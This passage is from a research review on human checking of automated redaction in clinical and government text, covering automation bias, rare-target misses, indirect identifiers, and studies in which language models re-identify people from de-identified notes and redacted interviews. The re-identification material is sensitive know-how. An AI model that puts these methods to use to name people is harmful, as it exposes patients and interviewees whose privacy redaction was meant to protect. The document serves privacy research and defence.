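McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, at the University of Glasgow, set the machine's accuracy themselves in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*. Their reviewers decided whether a whole government document contained sensitive information, a task related to redaction, which depends on finding the particular words. "Sensitive" meant exempt from release under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, either as personal information or because it could damage international relations. The reviewers also highlighted the passages they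 considered sensitive, but the researchers did not score the highlighting.

Eight people with a background in politics or international relations each reviewed three batches of 20 documents, with five sensitive documents in each batch. One batch had no classifier predictions. In another, a simulated classifier correctly labelled three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly labelled three of the other 15 as sensitive. In the third, all its labels were correct. The reviewers knew that the classifier could be wrong but not how often.

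| | No predictions | Imperfect classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents found | 33% | 58% | 85% |
| Other documents correctly cleared | 68% | 80% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Words per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Predictions made these reviewers faster and more accurate, but their accuracy without predictions was very low. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Professional reviewers would presumably do better without predictions and gain less from them. The answer key is also uncertain, because only one expert judged each document, and such experts agreed with one another only moderately in an earlier study.

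With the imperfect classifier, the reviewers scored 0.69 and the classifier alone scored 0.70, so on average human review did not improve on the classifier's accuracy. With the perfect classifier, review reduced accuracy because the reviewers wrongly removed six of its 40 correct "sensitive" labels (eight reviewers with five documents each), or 15%.

If reviewers overruled correct labels just as often with the imperfect classifier, they must have caught only about 16% of the sensitive documents it missed (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.16 ≈ 0.57), half the rate at which they found sensitive documents without predictions. Reviewers seem to have overlooked what the classifier overlooked, but the evidence is eight people's judgements of just two documents, which may have been unusually hard.

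The reviewers sped up as much with the classifier that missed two sensitive documents in five as with the one that missed none. They evidently did not adjust their pace to the classifier's reliability, which they had no good way of judging. McDonald and colleagues also used different documents in each condition. Those with predictions were about 20% longer on average, and reviewers tend to get through more words per minute on longer documents when each one requires a written comment. Some of the apparent gain in speed, and perhaps in accuracy, could therefore come from differences between the documents rather than from the predictions.

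The interface also displayed a confidence score with each prediction. Reviewers tended to agree with the classifier more often when the score was higher, but pairwise comparisons between confidence levels found no significant differences, and the score had no significant effect on reviewing speed. Reviewers read about 95 more words a minute when they agreed with a prediction than when they disagreed. Agreeing may save time, or clear-cut documents may be both quicker to judge and easier to agree on. The team had assigned the confidence scores largely at random, so the experiment cannot show whether scores that reliably indicated the classifier's errors would help.

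### Why the results conflict

The accuracy of the flags explains much of the disagreement about speed.

| Study | Detector | Time with flags | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Unadapted; two thirds of flags false | No change per mark | Recall 80%, against 82% |
| Syed and colleagues | Unadapted, off-the-shelf tagger | 15% longer | 3% more marks |
| Jonnagaddala and colleagues | Rules with local names and places added | 58–63% shorter per reader | 18.5 identifiers per report, against 18.1 |
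| DEFT | Tagger trained on the same hospital's notes | 40% shorter | Recall 98.9%, against 97.6% |

Only the detectors adapted to the local text saved time. Evidence from other annotation tasks is also mixed. South and colleagues cite one experiment in which flags on medical terms in clinical trial announcements saved time without reducing quality, and another in which flags from a third-party system slowed annotators down for little benefit.

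Flags of average quality can still help reviewers. In *Accelerating Clinical Text Annotation in Underrepresented Languages*, Xu, Loftsson and colleagues (2024) varied the recall and precision of flags on French-language notes at a Swiss university hospital and turned the annotation into a contest. They found that the contest and average-quality flags significantly shortened annotation time and raised quality. Because the contest was meant to motivate people, an office that adds flags to routine work may not see the same gain.

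The studies also measure different kinds of time. South and colleagues timed the gap between one mark and the next, while Jonnagaddala and colleagues totalled working hours, including discussion. Grouin, Lavergne and Névéol, in *Optimizing annotation efforts to build reliable annotated corpora for training statistical models*, treat reaching consensus as a separate time burden. In the Australian study, settling differences took 9.75 hours whether both annotators started from flags or from scratch. A team that counts those hours will report a smaller percentage saving than one that times a single reader.

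The effect of flags on privacy depends on how they save time. Reviewers no longer have to select and label each identifier themselves, which is harmless. But flags may also lead them to skim the unflagged text, which contains the identifiers the machine missed. In the Australian study, marking could account for the whole saving if each mark took four to five seconds, which is plausible. The faster annotator must then have been going through the text at well over 1,000 words and symbols a minute even without flags. If marking took less time than that, this annotator read faster with flags than without. In both cases, the annotator paid little attention to the text between the flags.

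The apparent gains in quality are uncertain too, because the DEFT and Australian answer keys came from marks people made on text that was already flagged. A fairer test would use a key made by people who never saw the flags, and would report the catch rate and the wrongful removal rate separately.

Most of these detectors were also weaker than the best current ones. A 2026 study of language-model suggestions concerns indirect identifiers, which a later section covers. The Australian annotators had to add or correct about three identifiers in every report, which constantly reminded them that the detector missed things. With a detector that found 98% of identifiers, they would have had about one to fix in every three reports.

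## Why reviewers overlook what the detector overlooked

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the detector's misses than their unaided recall suggests, either because those identifiers are harder to see or because flags change how people read. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving the same documents to two groups, showing flags to only one, and counting only the identifiers that the detector missed. If the group with flags finds fewer of them, the flags are responsible.

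The redaction studies described so far did not report this comparison, but a research group in London made it for breast screening, where *computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a specialist decides whether to call the patient back for tests. In its 2004 paper, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, the group examined cancers the software had failed to mark. Specialists working without the software recognised a little under half of them, and those working with it recognised about a fifth.

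Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, consider excessive trust in the software too simple an explanation for such misses, because they found the effect even among users who said they distrusted it. They describe several causes that can operate together. Four matter most for redaction: people check a reliable system less, flags draw their attention, they take unflagged text as cleared, and the identifiers that remain are rare. Nearly all the evidence comes from flight simulators, medical images and laboratory search tasks.

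### Checking a reliable system less

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

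After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching about a third of its failures, compared with roughly four in five for those whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

That second result makes it hard to say what the experiment predicts for redaction. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later studies and concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Although a reviewer reads only one document, judging flags may compete with searching the rest of the text, as steering competed with monitoring. If so, false flags make the problem worse. Alberdi and colleagues describe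 how false prompts use up time and concentration, so that people fail to finish searching even if they don't trust the software. South and colleagues' annotators had to deal with such prompts, since most of their flags were false.

A reviewer who has a doubt can also scroll back through the text, whereas someone in a simulator has to notice a malfunction as it happens.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence that people search less when they expect help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined a mammogram before the software showed its marks. They looked at less of the image than people who had no software, perhaps because they expected the marks to catch what they missed. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023)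 reports that people relied on the marks less when told that the software was more fallible.

Reviewers may be less careful simply because another checker is involved. Alberdi and colleagues compare this to social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the work. A reviewer who knows that a colleague or a final scan will check the document next has the same reason to relax.

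No redaction study described so far varied a detector's reliability to see how reviewers' searching changed. The closest is McDonald and colleagues' experiment on government documents, where reviewers read no more slowly with the imperfect classifier than with the perfect one.

### Attention drawn to the flags

A coloured highlight attracts the eye before the reader has decided where to look. Patterson and Kunar (2024) report in *The message matters* that marks on a mammogram influence people even when experimenters tell them to ignore the marks. The invented note about Ellen Parkinson had five highlighted stretches that could draw a reviewer's attention away from the unhighlighted "NRH".

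If captured attention were the main problem, a mark in the wrong place should cause more misses than no mark. In Kunar's experiments, students with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. The software drew a red box around 60 of the cancers, put the box somewhere else on the image for another 20, and drew no box for the last 20. The students missed more cancers when there was no box than when the box was in the wrong place, which seems to be evidence against captured attention as the main problem.

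But the students only had to answer whether a cancer was present. Someone misled by a misplaced box would answer yes and score a hit without having seen the real cancer. Kunar also calculated d′, which measures how well people tell images with a cancer from images without one, allowing for their general readiness to say yes. It was lowest with the misplaced boxes. So the marks may well have pulled attention away from the cancers, though some of the students were hardly looking. Kunar excluded one student who had answered most images in under a fifth of a second in one condition, and discarded 14% of the others' answers in that experiment because they were too fast or too slow.

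Flags could also make reviewers search less because they mark something already found. Radiologists use the term *satisfaction of search*, which *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* describes as errors that arise when finding one target makes people less likely to detect a second. On a flagged page, the reviewer sees several detected items before starting to search. It is unclear whether items found by software have the same effect as items the reviewer finds.

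None of the redaction studies recorded where reviewers looked, so this cause remains untested on redaction, but an organisation could get some evidence from its own errors. If flags distract people, reviewers should overlook a larger share of the detector's misses on pages with many flags. If people take unflagged text as cleared, that share should be highest on pages without any flags.

### Taking unflagged text as cleared

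Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a written message beside the image. In four experiments, 152 students each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The software detected 20 of those cancers and missed ten. Overall, the students still missed these ten more often than the other 20, although no mark had drawn their eyes elsewhere. The gap was wider when the software displayed a message such as "Cancer Absent" for images where it had detected no cancer than when it displayed nothing.

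The gap reflects both harm and the help that people got from correct announcements, and no group searched without the software to show how many cancers people would have found alone. In one of the four experiments, the students missed more of the announced cancers, which Patterson and Kunar cannot explain. Still, their results suggest that a redaction tool should not report "no identifiers found" on a page that someone is about to search.

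An earlier experiment did include an unaided group. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a basic simulator. Half had an automated aid, and the rest relied on the instruments alone (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). The researchers told the students with the aid that it could fail but that the other instruments were always right. These students responded to about 60% of the events the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid responded to almost all of the same events.

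Skitka and colleagues called these failures *errors of omission*. The students also made *errors of commission*, acting on wrong advice. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, they followed it about two-thirds of the time. In redaction, leaving "NRH" in the text because the detector did not flag it is an error of omission, and keeping the flag on "Foley" is an error of commission.

Alberdi and colleagues point out that people can learn, by sound reasoning, to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong. If most unprompted images contain no cancer, a missing prompt is evidence that an image has none. The evidence is even stronger for a reviewer of redacted text, because nearly every unflagged word is harmless, and each page where the reviewer finds no missed identifier reinforces the habit.

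They also describe a different cause of the same error. Reviewers may notice something doubtful but let it pass because the software did not flag it and they have become stricter about what to act on without a prompt. For example, a reviewer might see an unflagged "Parkinson", wonder whether it means the patient or the disease, and take the missing flag as the answer. Getting that reviewer to look at more of the text would not help. Such deference may be less common than simple oversight, which explained all the disagreements between the British clinicians, but those clinicians had no detector to defer to.

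The only evidence from a task close to redaction is again the Glasgow experiment. Its reviewers seemed to miss what the imperfect classifier missed, but that finding comes from just two documents.

### Wrong advice from newer systems

Recent medical experiments mostly test errors of commission. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false. The inexperienced doctors rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the marks and 23% with them. For the very experienced doctors, the figure was 63% both with and without the marks.

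*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

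People sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what second readers did after a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. In redaction, dismissing a correct detection would count towards the wrongful removal rate.

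Research on language models has found results similar to those of the older experiments. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT to 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received sound suggestions scored about 85%, and those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%.

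Language models might mislead people more than other software does, because fluent, confident writing can make an answer look better founded than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In redaction, the risk is probably greater when the reviewer sees a clean, rewritten note with a sentence saying it contains no identifiers than when the reviewer sees only flags, because a flag from a language model looks the same as a flag from a list of surnames.

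An organisation can learn more from these experiments about false flags than about missed identifiers. The results are consistent with the behaviour of South and colleagues' annotators, who left many false flags in place, but they don't show that people stop searching where the software has flagged nothing.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, and compared each combination with the person alone and the AI alone. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person and the AI. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI.

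The meta-analysis's result is a warning for redaction, a decision task in which a strong detector may well outperform the reviewer. But the pooled experiments cover many kinds of task and mostly measure overall accuracy. In redaction, a reviewer who never removes a correct flag cannot lower recall below the detector's own level, however little they search. The meta-analysis also cannot show which of the four causes produced the losses.

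### How rare the remaining identifiers are

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for targets in displays loosely resembling baggage x-rays, and varied how many of the displays contained one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but let half of their 20 participants press a key to reverse the answer they had just given.

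| Share of targets missed | Target in 50% of displays | In 10% | In 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Rarity may make reviewers miss identifiers even though they don't press a key for each line and can go back. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people who missed a rare target had usually seen it but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit, an error that would hardly matter in redaction. But Kunar cites several later studies in which people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even after researchers had removed such slips from the data.

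Wolfe and Van Wert proposed two causes for the part that remains. People give up searching sooner, and they demand stronger evidence before saying a target is there. Eye-tracking studies support the first, since people looking for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, cites the usual drop in false alarms as support for the second. A reviewer affected in both ways would skim and pass over doubtful strings.

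A detector makes unflagged identifiers rare. The Australian pathology reports average 737 tokens (words and symbols), according to Jonnagaddala and colleagues. *OpenDeID Pipeline for Unstructured Electronic Health Record Text Notes* counts 38,414 identifiers in the 2,100 reports, or 18.29 per report. (The 7.35 given in the original paper's abstract is the standard deviation.) Someone reading without a detector therefore meets an identifier about every 40 tokens (737 / 18.29).

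A detector with 98% recall misses 2% of the 18.29 identifiers in an average report, or about 0.37. At 737 tokens per report, the reader meets an unflagged identifier about once every 2,000 tokens (737 / 0.37). The same collection contains 144,183 sentences, so the gap can also be measured in sentences.

| Detector's recall | Unflagged identifiers per report | Tokens per unflagged identifier | Sentences per unflagged identifier |
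|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 18.3 | 40 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 400 | 38 |
| 98% | 0.37 | 2,000 | 190 |
| 99% | 0.18 | 4,000 | 375 |

Whether unflagged identifiers are as rare as the targets in laboratory studies depends on what counts as one search. If each sentence is a search, a detector with 98% recall reduces the frequency of targets from roughly one in every four sentences to one in every 190, which is rarer than in any condition Wolfe and colleagues tested. If each report is a search and misses fall at random, about 31% of reports would still contain an unflagged identifier, which is not rare by laboratory standards. The true share would be lower, because a detector that misses a name once often misses it again in the same report.

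Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per display, so in the rarest condition a target appeared at least every two and a half minutes or so. The Australian annotators went through flagged reports at 820 and 1,230 tokens a minute. With a detector that caught 98% of identifiers, they would come to an unflagged one at a similar rate, about every two minutes. In the American nursing notes, where identifiers were much sparser, the gap between unflagged identifiers would be about 9,500 words. A doctor reading at the pace of the 2004 experiment would encounter one every half hour, or about eight in a whole session.

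The flagged identifiers are still on the page, so identifiers in general have not become rare. But the effect also occurs when one kind of target is rarer than another. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments in which people searched continuously, which is closer to reading than searching one display at a time, and still missed the rarer of two targets more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees dozens of dates and names for every local abbreviation may be most likely to miss the abbreviations.

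Evidence from trained professionals is mixed. Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known cancers to a clinic's normal workload, and the readers missed 30% of them. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which the rarity of disease did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image are less prone to the hasty errors seen in the laboratory.

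Slowing people down does not reliably solve the problem, though. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. That finding is one argument for planting known identifiers in the text, which a later section covers.

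None of these experiments involved redaction, and the low recall of unaided readers in the sparse nursing notes is only weak support.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

The word "complacency" implies that reviewers are at fault. The human-factors researcher Neville Moray objected to this in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). Someone who watches a very reliable system should check it only occasionally, because attention is limited and other things need it more. Even a person who checks as often as they should will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must establish how much checking was appropriate and show that the person did less.

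Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out in advance which readings someone would need to inspect to verify each diagnosis. Participants inspected too few of them, though those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

The stronger reply for redaction is that a reviewer has no good way of knowing how reliable the detector is. A pilot usually learns of a missed malfunction soon enough, but a reviewer may never learn of a missed name. Reviewers see only the misses they catch, so a detector with 98% recall appears to have 99% to someone who catches half of its misses, and 99.8% to someone who catches a tenth. Searching less carefully therefore makes the detector look better, which makes it seem reasonable to search even less.

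The harm from a miss also falls on the patient, not the reviewer, so a choice that makes sense for a reviewer with a daily quota can be a bad one for the hospital. Suppose a detector finds 98% of identifiers in reports like the Australian ones, and a reviewer catches half of the rest. By a rough calculation, the reviewer has to read about 4,000 tokens for each identifier found. At the pace and pay of the doctors in the 2004 experiment (300 words a minute and $50 an hour), that takes 13 minutes and costs about $11. Many hospitals would pay that to keep a patient's name out of a public release.

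Moray was still right about where to place the blame. If quotas, silent failures and long stretches of harmless text make skimming sensible, telling reviewers to be more vigilant will achieve little. His argument also grows stronger as detectors improve. At 99.9% recall, the same reviewer would have to read for four and a half hours to find one identifier, at a cost of over $220.

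## Reviewing details that identify someone only in combination

A reviewer can judge names, dates and record numbers one at a time, but has to consider indirect identifiers together. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test collection built by researchers in Singapore, gives the example of a guest who writes to an accommodation provider asking for a fridge that stays cold, carbohydrate counts for the food and a juice box by the bed. Many people might ask for any one of these, but someone who asks for all three probably has diabetes, because insulin has to stay cold, people who take it count carbohydrates, and juice treats low blood sugar.

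A reviewer reading word by word would release the condition, because none of the three requests reveals it on its own. Checking every combination isn't practical either, since a page with 30 personal details contains 435 pairs and 4,060 trios.

The right answer also depends on who will read the text. The guest may want a clinic to know about the diabetes but not a landlord. In the invented note about Ellen Parkinson, a neighbour might recognise her at once from "retired harbour pilot", a detail that would mean very little to a researcher abroad. Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025) drew up the categories of indirect identifier in *Beyond De-Identification* with acquaintances, relatives and medical staff in mind, and point out that a witness to an accident could recognise the patient from a description of it. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free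 text*, a review of the risks in health research, considers the accuracy of de-identification together with the protections around the data, such as the UK's secure data environments. Two careful reviewers can disagree about a detail because they imagine different readers.

### How often people spot the combinations

The Singapore collection contains 5,000 synthetic messages, averaging 628 words. Each comes with a profile of its invented sender, covering eight attributes such as health, income and occupation, and a policy stating which of these the sender wants to share, wants to hide or doesn't mind revealing. Language models planted groups of two to four short phrases that together reveal an attribute. A group qualified only if each phrase alone moved a checking model less than 45% of the way from a chance guess to certainty, and the whole group moved it at least halfway. The messages also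 contain decoys that look revealing but aren't.

Four of the researchers served as reviewers. Each read 50 different messages, with the profile and policy at hand, and marked the groups of details that revealed something the sender wanted to hide. The 200 messages contained 126 of these target groups. After submitting an answer, the reviewer saw Claude Opus 5's proposals for the same message and could revise the answer.

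Quoting all of a group's phrases and naming the right attribute earns one point, quoting two phrases out of three earns 4/9, and naming an unrelated attribute earns nothing. Quoting unrelated phrases reduces the points earned. Dividing the total points by the number of groups reported gives a form of precision, and dividing them by the number of target groups gives a form of recall. The group score is the F1 of the two. Flagging something the sender wanted to share counts as two false reports.

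| | Reviewers unaided | Claude Opus 5 alone | Reviewers with its proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 23.0 | 60.1 | 53.7 |
| Precision, by credit | 34.8% | 62.6% | 59.1% |
| Recall, by credit | 17.1% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Target groups found at least in part | 45 of 126 | 94 of 126 | 82 of 126 |

The proposals raised the reviewers' score by 30.7 points, but the reviewers still scored 6.4 points below the model they were checking. The 95% interval for this gap runs from 1.1 to 11.5 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small.

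### Why review lowered recall

The counts in the last row give the values for the final recall formula in the first section. Claude Opus 5 found 94 of the 126 groups, so r is 74.6%. The reviewers kept 80 of those and removed 14, so the wrongful removal rate, w, is 14.9%. They recovered two of the 32 groups the model had missed, so the catch rate, c, is 6.3%.

**final recall = 0.746 × 0.851 + 0.254 × 0.063 = 0.651**

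Review lowered recall from 74.6% to 65.1%. To keep recall at 74.6%, the reviewers would have had to recover 14 of the 32 missed groups. If they had been able to add groups but not remove them, recall would have risen slightly, to 76.2%.

The reviewers' removals did little to improve precision. They kept 70 of the model's 111 proposed groups unchanged, edited 22, dropped 19, and added eight of their own. Of the resulting 100 groups, 18 matched no target, compared with 17 of the model's 111. The reviewers did better with individual phrases, dropping 43% of the unrelated phrases in the proposals but only 18% of the planted ones.

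The reviewers' unaided answers suggest that they caught only 6% of the model's misses because those groups were hard for people too, rather than because they deferred to the model. Before seeing any proposals, the reviewers had found 45 target groups, and 43 of these were still in their final answers. The final answers included only two groups that the model had missed, so at most four of the original 45 (those two and the two dropped) were among its misses. The reviewers had therefore found at least 41 of the 94 groups the model found (44%), but at most four of the 32 it missed (13%). Adding every unaided finding to the model's would have raised recall to at most 98 of 126, or 78%.

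The previous section suggested that catch rates could be low because the identifiers are harder to find or because flags change how people read. Here the difficulty of the missed groups explains most of the shortfall. But the reviewers had already searched each message before the proposals appeared, so the study can't show how much less they would have searched if the proposals had been there from the start.

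Some of the apparent errors may also be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. In a separate check of 795 planted groups, two reviewers agreed that the group revealed its attribute in 76.6% of cases, agreed that it did not in 4.7%, and split on the rest. Some of the 14 lost groups and some of the 32 that the model missed may therefore not have been very revealing.

### Whether the reviewers deferred to the models

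That separate check was part of a quality audit, which the researchers cite as evidence that reviewers did not defer. Two of the same four people reviewed each of 400 other messages that a panel of language models had already accepted for the collection. They applied 15 criteria, such as whether any single phrase revealed the attribute. Each reviewer first judged the message blind, then saw the panel's verdicts and reasons and could revise their judgment.

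The final human judgments differed from the panel's majority on 809 of 15,314 points (5.3%). In 802 of these, the reviewer failed a point the panel had passed. The researchers conclude that the reviewers did not defer to the panel.

The 802 are weaker evidence than they look. The panel had accepted all of these messages, so most of its verdicts were passes, and a reviewer who disagreed could usually do so only by failing something. The analysis also uses only the final judgments, so it can't show how often reviewers abandoned a blind judgment after seeing the panel's. Reviewers explicitly adopted 14,451 of the panel's verdicts and eventually departed from 348 of those, which is consistent with either honest agreement or deference.

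The size of the differences between the reviewers is better evidence of their independence. The strictest passed 109 of 200 messages on all the essential criteria, and the most lenient passed 192. If all four had followed the panel, those numbers would have been much closer.

The two studies are compatible. The audit mostly tested how reviewers judged evidence that was already marked, while the detection study also required them to find it. Reviewers in both studies were willing to overrule a model. In the detection study, this lowered recall, and the reviewers added few findings of their own to offset the loss.

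### How far the result carries over

The study was small, with four people reading 50 messages each, and the assisted score was below the model's for most but not all of them. The readers had also helped build the collection, so they knew what a planted group looks like. An outsider would probably find fewer of these groups. The planted phrases may also be easier to notice than real ones, because at least one judging model flagged the prose as unnatural in about half the messages it rated.

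The score is also stricter than redaction requires, because removing one phrase from a group of three may be enough to prevent the inference. On the full collection, Claude Opus 5's score rises from 67.9 to 74.7 under a rule that gives full credit for completeness whenever the phrases the model left unmarked no longer reveal the attribute.

The biggest difference from hospital redaction is that the reviewers looked for private facts about a sender, such as an illness or an income, rather than clues to the sender's name. They also had a list of the facts to protect, which someone redacting a discharge summary usually lacks. The 6% catch rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for clinical notes.

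People who did not help build a test also do badly at this kind of task. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short synthetic comments. Each comment allowed a language model to infer one personal attribute. The participants rated that attribute as inferable 48% of the time, whereas random answers would have scored 40%. They recognised clues to location in 67% of cases and clues to occupation in only 21%. How often they used chatbots made no detectable difference.

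Wang and colleagues then named the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time when given the same request. Most people reworded the text but left the clue in. In one comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace" but kept the references to an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. One participant prevented the inference by making all three details vaguer.

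The researchers examined 124 of the rewrites, chosen to include both successes and failures. Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67% of the cases where people tried it, and deleting it worked in 63%. Rewording, which can leave the same identifying fact in the text, worked in 37%. The selection makes these percentages too high as success rates, but the ranking is useful to reviewers.

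### Indirect identifiers in medical notes

Baroud and colleagues looked for indirect identifiers in 100 already de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a later version of the intensive-care database used in the 2004 experiment. Two annotators independently marked nine types of detail and then merged their marks. The team trained a tagger on part of the merged annotations.

| Type of detail | Number in 100 summaries | Agreement between annotators (F1) | Tagger's recall |
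|---|---|---|---|
| Ages and times | 4,006 | 0.89 | 97% |
| Hospital units and staff | 1,421 | 0.85 | 92% |
| Family | 273 | 0.87 | 96% |
| Habits and hobbies | 144 | 0.88 | 86% |
| Appearance | 132 | 0.62 | 59% |
| Circumstances, such as an accident | 99 | 0.59 | 23% |
| Work, insurance, criminal history | 59 | 0.78 | 71% |
| Other, such as language or ethnicity | 33 | 0.52 | 14% |
| Missed or paraphrased direct identifiers | 32 | 0.41 | 50% |

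The tagger did worst on several types that people also disagreed about, though its test set was small, with only 30 circumstances and four missed or paraphrased direct identifiers. Circumstances are a particular worry because someone can search for news reports of an unusual accident. *DP-IPI* (2026), which proposes a method for rewriting such details automatically, says they are hard to detect because they are rare and worded in many different ways.

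An overall score would hide this problem. The tagger's F1 across all marks was 0.85 because nearly nine in ten marks were times, units or staff. Its average F1 across the nine types was 0.55.

The summaries contained about 62 indirect identifiers each. A reviewer who deleted them all would also delete parts of the medical history, such as "postoperative day 5". Palacios and colleagues note that in children's cancer records, a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a patient even after every identifier on the standard list is gone. A reviewer could generalise the hospital and the date, but removing the diagnosis might make the record useless to researchers.

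### Re-identification by language models

Language models have made these combinations easier to exploit. *DIRI* (2024) masked everything in a set of clinical notes that existing tools recognised as identifying. Its system still matched 9% of patients to the right entry in a database of several thousand.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used a standard tool to remove the identifiers in 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. They trained a small language model to infer six facts about each patient or note, including sex, borough and type of insurance. The model inferred sex with over 99.7% accuracy. It predicted the borough nearly as well from de-identified notes as from the originals, and the diagnosis alone allowed better-than-chance predictions.

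The team then used the inferred facts to narrow down a patient database and picked someone at random from the matches. The best version of this attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common values. The attack requires a database of all the patients, which few outsiders have, and doesn't use anything an attacker might learn from social media, so the true risk for a particular patient could be much higher or lower.

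Attackers can identify people by searching the web, without a patient database. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, stripped direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and gave them to a model with web access. It correctly named 226 users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were easier targets than most. The team also tried real interviews from which the publisher had redacted identifying details, and named nine of 33 scientists, as far as manual checking could confirm. The main change is the cost, since according to Lermen and colleagues the models relied on clues a skilled investigator would also recognise.

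*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the closest test of ordinary redaction. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people and asked models to name those people. The five best set-ups identified 47 to 48% of them. Some models identified 15 to 28% without searching the web, so blocking web search would not fully protect anyone.

Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had succeeded.

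| Treatment of the text | Share of attacks that named the right person |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Standard tool masks names, places and similar items | 62.0% |
| The same, followed by paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Trained model selects revealing passages for redaction | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% |

After the standard masking, at least one model could still name the person in 85.3% of these interviews. The clues were ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job combined with a project and a time period. Adding false details hid identities better than masking, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

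The interviews concerned people who had described themselves publicly online, so hospital patients with little online presence should be harder to identify. Still, the test shows that a reviewer can't conclude that a page is anonymous just because every name on it is masked.

### A different kind of review

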